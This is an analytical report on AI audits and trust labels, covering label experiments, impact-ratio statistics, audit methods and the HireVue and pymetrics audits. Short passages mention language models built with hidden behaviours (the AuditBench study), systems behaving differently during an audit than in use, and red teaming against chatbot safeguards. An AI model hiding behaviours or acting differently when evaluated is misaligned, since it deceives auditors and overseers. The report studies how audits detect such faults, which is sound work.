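Another explanation, which Tausch and colleagues take from earlier research, is that labels help only up to a tipping point, because a seal adds little for people who already trust a system. The Swiss survey fits this explanation, since trust rose more for the high-stakes systems, where it had started lower. But in the British experiment, the label worked equally well for music and for hiring, which doesn't fit. The explanation doesn't seem to fit the robo-adviser either, because people didn't appear to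 trust it too much already for a label to help. Its score without one was close to the middle of the scale.

Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Tausch and colleagues cite an analysis of two large surveys in which about 71% of investors with experience of robo-advisers called certification very important in choosing a financial adviser. In their own experiment, participants who had to name a sum to invest gave a certified AI about as much as an uncertified one. People can call certification important in a survey without giving anything up, but when they decide how much to invest, they also have to weigh the risk of the portfolio, their own finances and their feelings about AI.

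Research on warnings shows a similar gap between opinion and influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that tended to flatter them, and some saw a label warning of this tendency. The warning lowered moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations and made people slightly less likely to say they would return to it, but it had only a limited effect on how much the chatbot's advice swayed them. A researcher who had measured only trust would have overestimated the label's practical effect, though an audit badge, which is meant to raise trust, might work differently.

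### After people have used the system

People judged nearly all these labels without having used the system. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an experiment of the same name in which 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The researchers varied whether the system was certified and how reliable it was. Before using it, people trusted a certified system more (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant about its errors (3.67 against 3.87). They could not yet tell how reliable it was, so the certificate made them less vigilant with unreliable systems too.

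Once people had used the system, its reliability influenced their trust most, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect. Certification hurt unreliable systems in one respect, because it had raised expectations and the disappointment reduced trust. A company with a poor product could therefore lose by advertising a certificate if its customers find out that the product is poor.

With unreliable systems, the certificate also helped by making people more likely to follow the AI's advice when it was correct. Good reliance requires both this and rejecting the advice when it is wrong.

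Tausch and colleagues found that investment returns affected trust in an adviser more than labels did. At the end of their experiment, they told participants that five imaginary years had passed and that the adviser had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year. This news substantially changed ratings of trust and dependability, whereas the adviser's certificate or proof had barely affected them. The returns were weak evidence of the adviser's quality, however, because a sound adviser can lose money in a bad market. A loss also does not contradict the proof, which concerned only whether the AI respected the client's wishes.

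Both experiments gave people clear feedback, which employers who buy hiring tools rarely get. First impressions from a badge could therefore last much longer in hiring than they did in the laboratory.

### Does trust follow the quality of the audit?

A label that raises trust in every system by the same amount does harm as well as good. Suppose users follow a sound tool's advice in 60% of cases and an unsound tool's in 40%, and a badge on both tools raises these figures to 75% and 55%. Users now follow the sound tool more often, but they also follow the unsound one more often and are no better at telling the two apart. For trust to become better calibrated, meaning high where a system deserves it and low where it does not, the gap between the two figures has to widen.

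None of the label experiments tested whether a better audit widens this gap. De Almeida and colleagues' second experiment came closest. Some participants saw a longer label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and their cognitive trust was 0.55 points higher than with the plain label. The longer label told people more about what the certificate was supposed to cover but gave no further evidence of how anyone had tested the system, so a company could get the same benefit by adding words to its label without improving the audit.

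The same team concludes from the third experiment that a single label could serve many kinds of AI, since it worked equally well for high-stakes and low-stakes uses. That result is better for people who design labels than for people who rely on them, because a hiring tool needs a very different audit from a music recommender, and people who trust the same label equally on both are not asking what the auditor examined.

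Tausch and colleagues varied the strength of the evidence more directly. One adviser had a certificate covering standards and processes, while the other had a proof that was supposed to guarantee a specific property of the adviser for every possible customer. The proof should have been much more persuasive to anyone who cared about that property, but trust in the two advisers was almost identical, at 3.06 and 3.04. However, neither form of assurance raised trust at all, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would weigh a strong audit against a weak one when labels do have an effect.

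Research on web seals suggests that people assume a label covers more than it does. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal certifying an online shop's business and security practices, in which shoppers who saw the seal also expected better products. The hospital manager who took Larkfield's badge as proof of fairness to nurses made the same kind of mistake, which resembles the "expectations gap" in financial auditing.

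The best evidence that people can use partial information well comes from an experiment without audits. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026), Erlei, Cau and colleagues paid 330 people to make 30 decisions each about skin cancer images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned £0.10 per correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad.

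Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and a third of the bad ones. Those bad systems had done well in tests but failed in use because their data was flawed. A high score resembled a favourable audit with a narrow scope, because it was true but left out something that mattered.

How reliably a high score indicated a good system depended on how many of the ten systems were bad. Seven of the eight high-scoring systems were good when three of the ten were bad, but only one of four was good when nine were bad. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, so participants would have done better to ignore the AI when nine systems were bad.

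| Bad systems out of ten | Systems with a high score | Good ones among these | Chance that a high scorer is right | Extra correct answers per ten decisions when people saw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |

The scores helped people pick better systems but did not change how often they delegated decisions. People still delegated far too many decisions when nearly all the systems were bad. Those who saw no scores learned little about how common bad systems were, even with feedback after each answer. They overestimated the share of bad systems in the best market and underestimated it in the other two.

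Giving people full information did not correct how much they relied on the systems either. In a group of 30 people who also saw the quality of each system's data, everyone could identify a system that was right 90% of the time, but they delegated only 58% of their decisions. So people may use an audit sensibly to choose between products and still rely too much or too little on the one they choose.

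In the study by Erlei and colleagues, every system had to show its score, so participants could spot a bad system at once by its low score. Readers of company websites lack this advantage because voluntary badges show only the good results. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) studies data security and privacy labels meant to produce distrust in AI products where it is appropriate, as well as trust. Few companies would pay to display an unfavourable label, so such labels would probably need legal backing.

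Researchers could easily test directly whether employers respond to the quality of an audit. They could show employers the same hiring tool with one of two audit summaries. In one, the auditor tests the current version on independent data for every legally protected group. In the other, the auditor checks a sample of the vendor's own figures for an older version. If employers relied on the tool equally in both cases, they would be responding to the word "audit" and ignoring what the audit covered. The researchers could also vary whether the tool was fair, and count how often employers followed its good and bad recommendations.

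### Purchases and investments

Evidence about real purchases comes mainly from products other than algorithms, and Erlei and colleagues review several examples. Prominent hygiene grades drew customers to cleaner restaurants and led restaurants to improve, and published ratings changed which health insurance plans people joined. In experiments, buyers paid considerably more for quality that a credible third party had verified. Published quality scores for healthcare also changed patients' choices, but gave providers a reason to select patients who would raise their scores.

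These findings are stronger evidence than questionnaire answers because they concern what people did, but they may not carry over to AI. Erlei and colleagues note that most such evidence is about products that are fairly simple to regulate and whose quality customers discover through use, which is seldom true of hiring software.

Business buyers also differ from the people in the label experiments. A hospital that wants to buy Larkfield's tool can ask for the full audit report, try the tool on its own past applications and demand a contract that compensates it if the tool fails, so it might give a badge less weight than a consumer would. But where purchasing rules require a certificate, an audit can increase sales without changing anyone's beliefs, and a survey about trust would not detect that effect.

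There is even less evidence about investors. Participants in the robo-adviser experiment imagined investing through an AI system, which is a different decision from buying shares in the company that makes it. None of these studies measured whether a company's share price, funding or sales rose after it published an AI audit. Such a study would be difficult because many AI vendors are private companies that don't disclose their sales figures. A vendor may also announce an audit together with a new product or a large contract, which would make it hard to tell what customers and investors were responding to.

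## What can each kind of audit establish, and what does it leave untested?

The method an auditor uses limits what an audit badge can mean, but people who see the badge seldom know what that method was. An auditor who reads policies will not discover that a tool ranks women too low, and one who analyses hiring records will miss women who gave up halfway through the application form. The table lists seven common methods and the strongest conclusion Larkfield's auditor could draw from each if it found no problem.

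| Method | Access the auditor needs | Strongest sentence a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Review of policies and documents | Policies, test records, minutes of meetings | "Larkfield has a bias-testing procedure and, according to its records, staff followed it for version 3.2." |
| Interviews with people affected | Contact with applicants, including rejected ones | "None of the 20 applicants we interviewed described unfair treatment." |
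| Analysis of outcome data | Records of who applied and who got through, with their sex and race | "From January to June, the tool selected women for these jobs at no less than 80% of the rate for men." |
| Black-box testing | Permission to submit inputs and see outputs | "In 5,000 pairs of test applications, swapping a man's name for a woman's changed the score by less than one point." |
| White-box examination | Code, model, training data, internal records | "No input to version 3.2 records an applicant's sex or race, and every release goes through a bias test." |
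| Expert adversarial testing | At least black-box access, plus specialists and time | "Four specialists spent three weeks trying to make the tool favour unqualified applicants, and failed." |
| Continuous retesting | Lasting access to the live system | "The impact ratio has stayed above 0.80 in every monthly test so far." |

Each of these seven sentences applies only to a particular version, period, number of people or set of inputs. Even together, they don't support Larkfield's headline, "Independent audit confirms our hiring AI is fair", because they could all be true of a tool that treats older applicants badly.

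### Documents and interviews

In a document review, the auditor reads the company's policies, test plans and records and compares them with a standard and with each other. This is cheap and can expose plain failures, such as a bias test that the policy requires but nobody ran. But Brundage and colleagues expect a short audit of this kind to miss differences between what the documents describe and what staff do. To find those, the auditor has to trace some past decisions, asking for each test result, its date and who approved the release. This shows whether the company followed its procedure, but doesn't test whether the procedure works.

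Interviews with the people a system affects can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. Suppose Larkfield's form requires an explanation for every gap in employment, and many women returning from maternity leave give up on it. Because they never apply, the selection rates don't include them. Under US federal guidelines on employee selection, reproduced in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), even a small difference in selection rates can count against an employer who has disproportionately discouraged applicants of one race, sex or ethnic group.

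Interviews can reveal a problem, but they are much weaker evidence that there isn't one. Rejected applicants rarely know why they failed or how others fared, and nobody can detect a five-percentage-point gap in selection rates from a single rejection. The choice of interviewees can also bias the findings, especially if the company supplies the names.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

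An auditor with outcome data can compare what happened to different groups. For hiring tools, the usual measure is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's. Under the federal guidelines, agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact. They generally don't treat a higher ratio that way, but a smaller difference can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". If the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may look at a longer period or at similar uses of the same procedure elsewhere.

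The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives the US government legal opinions, concluded in June that the guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading" of the federal law on job discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law, plans to rescind them. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Auditors can still calculate the ratio either way, but a pass at 0.80 may soon give American employers less reassurance about their legal risk.

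The ratio also has a statistical weakness. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 50 of 200 women. The rates are 30% and 25%, so the ratio is 0.83, a pass. With only 400 applicants, though, a few decisions either way would have changed the result. The standard way to allow for this uses the natural logarithm of the ratio, which is −0.182 here and has a standard error of

√((1 − 0.30)/60 + (1 − 0.25)/50) = 0.163

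The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from −0.502 to 0.138, which converts back to ratios of about 0.61 to 1.15. The data are therefore compatible with a tool that selects women at about three-fifths the rate of men and with one that slightly favours women.

The ratio for these 400 people is exactly 0.83, and an auditor can truthfully report it. The interval matters when a buyer uses that figure to predict the ratio for the next 400. At the same selection rates, the audit would need about 12,300 applicants in each group for the whole interval to lie above 0.80.

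Larkfield's sample was large enough to show that its tool passes the four-fifths rule. If its 40,000 applications came equally from men and women, the interval around its ratio of 0.85 runs from 0.82 to 0.88, which is above the 0.80 threshold. In a sample of that size, a gap this large is also very unlikely to be due to chance, so the tool almost certainly does select women less often than men.

Small samples can produce failures as easily as passes. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, used 24 invented profiles in a hiring task. One of the study's 34 comparisons had a ratio of 0.774, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. A separate test suggested that this difference was not due to chance. The paper still calls the ratio a screening statistic, partly because the rule does not account for sampling error and so is easily triggered in small samples.

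One remedy is to declare adverse impact only when the ratio is below 0.80 and the difference is statistically significant. This prevents many false alarms, but it makes the audit easier to pass for jobs with few applicants. If the tool had selected 46 of the 200 women, the ratio would have been 0.77, but the difference would not have been significant. A vendor could then report "no statistically significant adverse impact" simply because few people had applied.

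No version of the ratio adjusts for qualifications. A low ratio may reflect a real difference between applicants, and a tool that picks at random would score close to 1 even though it would be useless to the employer.

### How pooling hides a gap

Vendors often combine results from many jobs, which makes the sample larger but can hide what happens in each job. In this example, the same tool screens applicants for two jobs.

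| | Group 1 selected | Group 2 selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 80 of 160 (50%) | 84 of 240 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Job B | 24 of 240 (10%) | 8 of 160 (5%) | 0.50 |
| Both jobs together | 104 of 400 (26%) | 92 of 400 (23%) | 0.88 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule for each job but passes comfortably when the two jobs are combined. Most of group 2 applied for Job A, where everyone has a much better chance, and this raises the group's overall selection rate enough to hide most of the gap.

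Pooling has also hidden real gaps. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all positions, pymetrics' models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and the ratio for every other racial group was also above 0.80. The researchers then tested each position separately, as the federal guidelines require, using both the ratio and a significance test. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 136 (17.6%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Some of these would arise by chance in so many tests, and correcting for this lowered the share to 10.6%. About 26% of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact against them.

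Only 40% of the applicants in these data had stated their race, so the results may not hold for the rest. The results also come from real applicants, whereas pymetrics checked its models before release on a separate panel with equal numbers from each group, according to Wilson and colleagues. A model that passes the check on such a panel can still fail when tested on the people who apply.

Reporting race and sex separately can hide gaps in the same way. Suppose a tool selects 20 of 100 White men, 40 of 100 White women, 40 of 100 Black men and 20 of 100 Black women. Men and women are both selected at a rate of 30%, as are Black and White applicants. The audit would therefore report a ratio of 1.00 for both race and sex, even though Black women were selected at half the rate of White women.

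Auditors can check groups that combine traits, such as race and sex, but the smaller a group is, the more its results vary by chance. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) tested methods for reducing bias on US census survey data. When a method narrowed a gap by race or by sex, it made matters worse for combined groups in 69.9% of cases. The same pattern appeared in 55.0% of comparisons between two ordinary models that differed only in the random numbers used to run the audit. Tomar concludes that a published rate needs this kind of baseline beside it, because most of the apparent harm could have come from running the audit again.

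### Testing from the outside

In black-box testing, the auditor submits inputs and studies the outputs without seeing how the system produces them. The auditor can change one detail of an application, keep everything else the same and see whether the score changes, which past hiring records don't allow. The auditor can also test a system before anyone depends on it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every AI audit should have at least this much access, because the results are concrete evidence about the particular system under audit and the method works regardless of the system's internal design.

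Black-box auditing can work very well on a small model. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, while others treated a known risk factor as protective or contained an implausible jump in risk. The auditor, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, could only submit patient data and read the predictions. It audited each copy three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

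The auditor also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of those were present in the model but too small to count, while 15% of the 1,089 were not in the model at all. A company could use such a list to find faults, but someone would have to verify each item before publishing it.

These models took only 25 inputs, and each planted subgroup included 6% to 13% of patients. A chatbot accepts any text, so an auditor can test only a tiny fraction of possible inputs and could easily miss a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations.

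Black-box tests also can't establish whether a model is right about the world. Liu and Yang's auditor very accurately described what the models computed, and it listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unaltered models, such as a link between two symptoms and a worse outcome. Only 11% of these relationships held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs. To check whether a model's predictions are correct, an auditor needs data on what happened to people afterwards.

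### What a clean safety test rules out

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 300 harmful requests and it refuses every one. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of refusing all 300. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test rules out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. At a rate near 1%, a million such requests would produce about 10,000 failures.

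As a rule of thumb, after *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000, an auditor needs about 30,000 clean trials. By the same rule, if 20 randomly chosen applicants all report fair treatment in interviews, roughly 15% of all applicants could still have a complaint.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the auditor wrote ten requests and reworded each one 30 times, the 300 trials may provide little more evidence than ten, and ten clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of 26%. The calculation also applies only to inputs like those tested. A chatbot that refuses 300 short requests in English may comply in another language or at the end of a long conversation, and testing more short English requests won't reveal this. A system may also behave differently during an audit than in ordinary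 use.

### Expert adversarial testing

Specialists can find failures that a fixed list of questions misses, because they adapt each attempt to what they learned from the last. In this work, often called red teaming, a biologist might look for dangerous advice, or a security expert might try to get past a chatbot's safeguards. One successful attempt proves that a failure is possible. But *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that red teaming does not measure how common failures are. The rule of thumb for clean trials doesn't apply, since the specialists' attempts are neither independent nor typical of ordinary use.

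Whether a test comes back clean therefore depends heavily on who ran it, how long they had and what access they were given. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the time allowed for testing before a release ranges from none, or less than a week, to more than 20 working days. With more time, testers can design methods for the particular model, correct their own mistakes and repeat tests. If testers have only the public product, its safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, and usage limits may keep them from running enough trials for a reliable result.

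Brundage and colleagues give an example of a suitably modest conclusion: in three weeks, the auditors found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They warn that an audit this short would miss abilities that only sophisticated testing brings out. The conclusion is partly a description of the testers' effort, and would be more informative if it included their expertise and the methods they tried.

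### Why access matters

White-box access lets an auditor examine a system's inner workings as well as its outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued for it in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), when voluntary outside audits of leading AI models were mostly black-box. They define white-box access as full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the ability to train it further. They put code, training data, documents and the company's own test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box, and reveals some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers.

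One argument for white-box access, which lets auditors examine and modify the model itself, is that an auditor who sees only outputs has to guess which inputs matter, and there are far too many to try them all. With white-box access, the auditor can use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that cause failures, or train the model further to see whether it has dangerous abilities that don't show up under ordinary questioning.

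Access also lets the auditor study a system's parts separately. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request because the model declines it or because a filter blocks the answer, and an auditor testing from outside can't tell which. The difference matters if someone later steals the model and runs it without the filter. Access to training data and documents also lets the auditor trace a fault to its cause and aim tests at likely weak points.

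Auditors who read a hiring tool's code can settle questions that its outputs leave open. Wilson and colleagues read the pymetrics code and confirmed that the models did not use applicants' sex or race as inputs. That does not rule out adverse impact, because other inputs can be related to race, and Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in positions where applicants had only played games.

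More recent experiments suggest that access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a better audit. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret political loyalty. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses at the behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tool, which used a second AI to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%.

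No white-box tool did as well. As a group, these tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the models that were easier to audit but made almost no difference on others, and one tool cut overall success to 22.3%. The investigator sometimes ignored a tool, failed to pick out the useful evidence or drew the wrong conclusion from it. Liu and Yang also found little benefit when they gave their auditor the weights of two small neural networks. Its description explained 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions, up from 94.7% without the weights.

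These results weaken the argument that auditors with more access will find more hidden faults, at least with current tools. The AuditBench investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might use the same tools better. Even the best black-box tool failed in 42% of runs, so the experiment doesn't show that black-box audits are reliable. It also didn't test other uses of access, such as checking whether the audited model is the one customers use or whether the company published only its best test results.

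Charnock and colleagues separate access to the model from two other things an auditor needs, information about it and time. They propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| 2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in abilities |
| 3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the auditor's results |

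Charnock and colleagues expect auditors with more access to miss fewer dangers and exaggerate fewer, because these auditors can repeat tests and interpret the results in context. The researchers think that secure systems, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms for documents can probably prevent leaks, as they do in other industries.

Cost is another obstacle. By a very uncertain estimate from Brundage and colleagues, a limited audit of one leading AI system might cost $300,000 to $600,000. A months-long audit with grey-box access might cost $1 million or more.

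### How long a result lasts

An audit describes a system as it was during the audit. The most obvious reason for a result to go out of date is a new version, such as the version 4.0 that the hospital bought from Larkfield. But a system can also change while its underlying model stays the same. A company might rewrite a chatbot's standing instructions, loosen its filters or let it search the web. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

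A tool that passed an audit can later fail because its users changed, even if the software did not. In the pooling example, group 2 applied mostly for Job A. Suppose that next year both groups split evenly between the two jobs, and the tool selects the same percentage of each group for each job as before. Group 1's overall selection rate becomes 30% and group 2's becomes 20%. The pooled ratio falls from 0.88 to 0.67, so the tool fails.

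Changing the cut-off score can have the same effect. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, but group 2's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. An employer who interviews everyone above group 1's average selects 50% of group 1 and 42% of group 2, a ratio of 0.84. If the employer raises the cut-off so that only 10% of group 1 passes, 6.9% of group 2 passes, and the ratio falls to 0.69. Wilson and colleagues report that pymetrics tested each model at two cut-offs, but clients could set their own.

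In continuous retesting, an auditor with lasting access repeats the same measurements automatically and investigates when the results change. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the schedule to how fast each thing changes. An auditor might review management and safety culture once or twice a year, examine each major release or serious incident as it happens, and monitor the system's behaviour continuously. They also want a certificate to lapse, or at least carry a warning, when a condition it depends on no longer holds. It is hard to decide which changes are large enough to matter, and they acknowledge that there is no agreement on this yet.

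Frequent testing can be expensive because each round may need thousands of queries. Hartmann and colleagues developed a method that needs far fewer. It maintains two stand-in models that both fit the system's outputs so far, one with the largest plausible gap between two groups and one with the smallest, and then queries the real system on the texts where their predictions differ most. They tested it on a deliberately biased hate-speech detector, measuring how much better the detector ranked comments about one group than about another. On average, the method needed 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for conventional sampling. On a commercial language model that matched biographies to professions, it needed 340 instead of 1,748. The auditor still needs the correct answers and the group each text concerns, which are often the hardest information to obtain.

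Chance also affects small repeated tests. If a tool's true impact ratio is 0.83 and the auditor checks 200 men and 200 women each month, the measured ratio will fall below 0.80 in about four months out of ten, even though the tool hasn't changed. A company that publishes only the good months could keep its badge indefinitely. If the auditor raises an alarm after every bad month, people will soon stop responding. The auditor therefore needs larger samples or a rule, set in advance, for how many bad months count as a failure.

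## How do companies' public claims compare with what the auditors examined?

Companies rarely describe an audit in their advertising as the auditor described it. In the five cases below, companies promoted hiring software, gunshot detectors and face recognition by citing outside audits or tests, or by claiming an accuracy that such tests could check. One company had a careful audit and described it slightly too broadly. The US government accused another of having no adequate evidence for its claims. In the other cases, much of what the companies wrote could be defended one sentence at a time, but a reader would probably have taken it to cover far more than anyone had examined.

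### HireVue and ORCAA

HireVue sells software that records job interviews on video and scores the candidates. In a press release, HireVue (2021) summed up an audit by Cathy O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, by quoting the auditor's report: "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues."

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of the software, a set of ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. These assessments score recorded answers and computer games in eight areas, such as adaptability and problem solving. The highest-ranked candidates go on to an interview, the lowest-ranked are rejected, and a person reviews the rest.

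The auditors mainly asked people, "How could this fail, and what would that mean for you?" They interviewed HireVue's data scientists, psychologists and lawyers, as well as outsiders including a customer, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. They then entered the answers in a grid of people and concerns, worked with HireVue to pick out the most serious concerns, and listed steps for the company to take. ORCAA calls the process "an extended conversation". It is good for finding problems that a statistical test would miss, but poor for measuring how large they are.

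The conversation produced four areas of concern:

- Scores might differ between groups. HireVue already tested for this by race, ethnicity, gender and age, but had not yet studied regional accents among native English speakers.
- The assessments might not work equally well for everyone. The software passed about 5% of videos to a human reviewer because they contained too little to score, and the rate differed between ethnic groups.
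- Some candidates might refuse the assessment or give up partway, and HireVue found signs that some groups gave up more often.
- Some candidates didn't understand what the assessment was looking for.

HireVue traced the second problem largely to very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. It began scoring these answers by algorithm, and the difference in human review disappeared. ORCAA doesn't report what scores the candidates then received. If the algorithm gives short answers low scores, the change could have left these candidates worse off even though it removed the difference in human review.

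ORCAA also concluded that HireVue's process ensures that every assessment complies with the main legal standard on race, ethnicity, gender and age. ORCAA's report describes the tests behind this conclusion but gives no impact ratio for any real assessment, only an invented one to explain the calculation.

| | HireVue's press release | ORCAA's report |
|---|---|---|
| What works as advertised | "[HireVue] assessments" | "The assessments", meaning the ready-made ones for early-career candidates |
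| How typical the audited case was | "a representative use case" | "not necessarily common or representative" of the business |
| What the audit left out | No mention | Custom assessments, which might predict sales or performance reviews |
| Problems | No mention | Four areas of concern, some with fixes still planned or in progress |
| Whether the fixes worked | A promise of further collaboration | ORCAA took HireVue's word for which fixes were in place |

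In the first row, ORCAA wrote "The assessments", referring to the product covered in its report. HireVue's press release replaced "The" with the company's own name in square brackets. This is the usual way to clarify a quotation, but here it turned a finding about one product into a statement about the whole range. The next sentence of the release does name the early-career assessment, but calls it representative.

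Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution criticised the release in a Fast Company article later that month, which Low (2021) reposted as *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*. Engler argued that HireVue had used a partial quotation to suggest that the audit cleared all its assessments, although the auditors had not examined the most criticised kinds. He had to agree not to share the report before downloading it, so he could not quote the passages that would have settled the matter. *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, a longer Brookings paper, argues that under clear professional standards the HireVue exercise might count as a case study and not an audit.

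According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, ORCAA did not examine the software's code or training data. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, replied that the company had placed no limits on the auditors' access and had been open to any kind of audit, and that ORCAA had asked to focus on one use. She told HR Brew that ORCAA had requested several specific analyses of the data and models and that HireVue had supplied them all.

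The two accounts are compatible, because an auditor can have unlimited access and still rely on analyses by the company's own staff. Zuloaga's reply is a good answer to anyone who suspected HireVue of hiding its code, but the audit still wasn't a test of the code. She also defended the word "representative", saying that the audited case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. That may be true, but ORCAA had declined to say so, and had encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" case because hard cases are more informative.

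HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied misrepresenting the audit, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, linked the complaints about the release to the lack of any legal standard for audits. He said an algorithm audit was whatever the chosen auditor offered.

### Why HireVue dropped facial analysis

The same press release announced that HireVue had removed "visual analysis", the scoring of candidates' facial movements, from new assessments. HireVue had made this change early in 2020, before ORCAA began work in April, and the release presents the removal and the audit as independent. Readers could still easily have concluded that the audit had led to the removal, or that the auditors had approved the result.

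*In re HireVue* describes a complaint that EPIC, a privacy group, made to the Federal Trade Commission in November 2019, and cites HireVue's statement that facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a candidate's score. Zuloaga later told Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, that non-verbal data usually added about 0.25% to a model's predictive power, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. If both figures are right, facial movements could noticeably change a candidate's score while adding little to its accuracy. Parker said the benefit of analyzing facial expressions wasn't worth the concern it caused.

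Existing models kept their visual features until their annual review, so some employers could still have been using those features when the release came out. ORCAA recorded the phase-out and people's worry that the software would flag candidates with head or face coverings more often, but it did not test whether facial analysis had been fair.

### pymetrics and Northeastern University

The claim that pymetrics asked outsiders to check was much more specific. Its documentation stated that "all pymetrics models are proactively de-biased before they are deployed", and explained that this meant passing the four-fifths rule. In the original report, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, turned this into five questions:

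1. Does the code calculate the four-fifths rule correctly?
2. Do the models use applicants' race or sex as an input?
3. Could someone get a biased model past the test by supplying bad data?
4. Would the company's safeguards catch a careless or dishonest employee?
5. Could the way pymetrics prepares its data make the test misleading?

The auditors examined eight code files, one a blank template and the others from seven real projects, each for a different job. Pymetrics had picked five of the projects at random from the previous six months, and a sixth because the client had asked for major changes to the bias test. The seventh came with all its data, and the auditors gave it most of their attention. Seven projects is a small sample for a company with more than 600 active that year, but six of the seven used essentially the same code, which is some reason to think the company's other projects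 did too.

To answer the third question, the auditors acted as a dishonest client. A pymetrics model is trained on the game results of an employer's best staff, so an employer could corrupt it by, for example, having one person play 50 times as 50 invented employees. The auditors manipulated these data in various ways, and each time the software either produced a model that passed the test or could not release one.

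On the fifth question, the auditors found a possible fault. When players skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median result for all players. Some groups had more gaps than others, and groups also played differently, so this method might have distorted the bias test. The auditors tried several other ways of filling the gaps, and the model passed the four-fifths rule with all of them, even when it selected only the top fifth of players.

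Wilson and colleagues took several precautions because pymetrics was paying for the audit. The company paid the university in full, through a grant, before it received the findings. The auditors did not disclose their tests in advance. They published the contract, the budget and a non-compete agreement, which are still available through *Algorithm Audits*, a web page about the project. Apart from an initial press release, the contract required each side to get written approval before using the other's name in promotion, and both had to describe their relationship accurately.

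The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, but with many exclusions. They did not examine whether the games measure anything useful or whether high scorers do their jobs well. Wilson told HR Brew that he was not a cognitive scientist and didn't feel qualified to judge. The auditors also left out combined groups such as Black women, models customised for particular clients, and the checks pymetrics said it ran on models already in use.

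Brookings found this audit much more thorough than HireVue's, although the audit gave no bias figures for the finished models. Ryan Carrier, who runs ForHumanity, which trains AI auditors, told HR Brew that neither company's report was a real audit and that both were "a consulting gig", since the field had no independent standards or certified practitioners.

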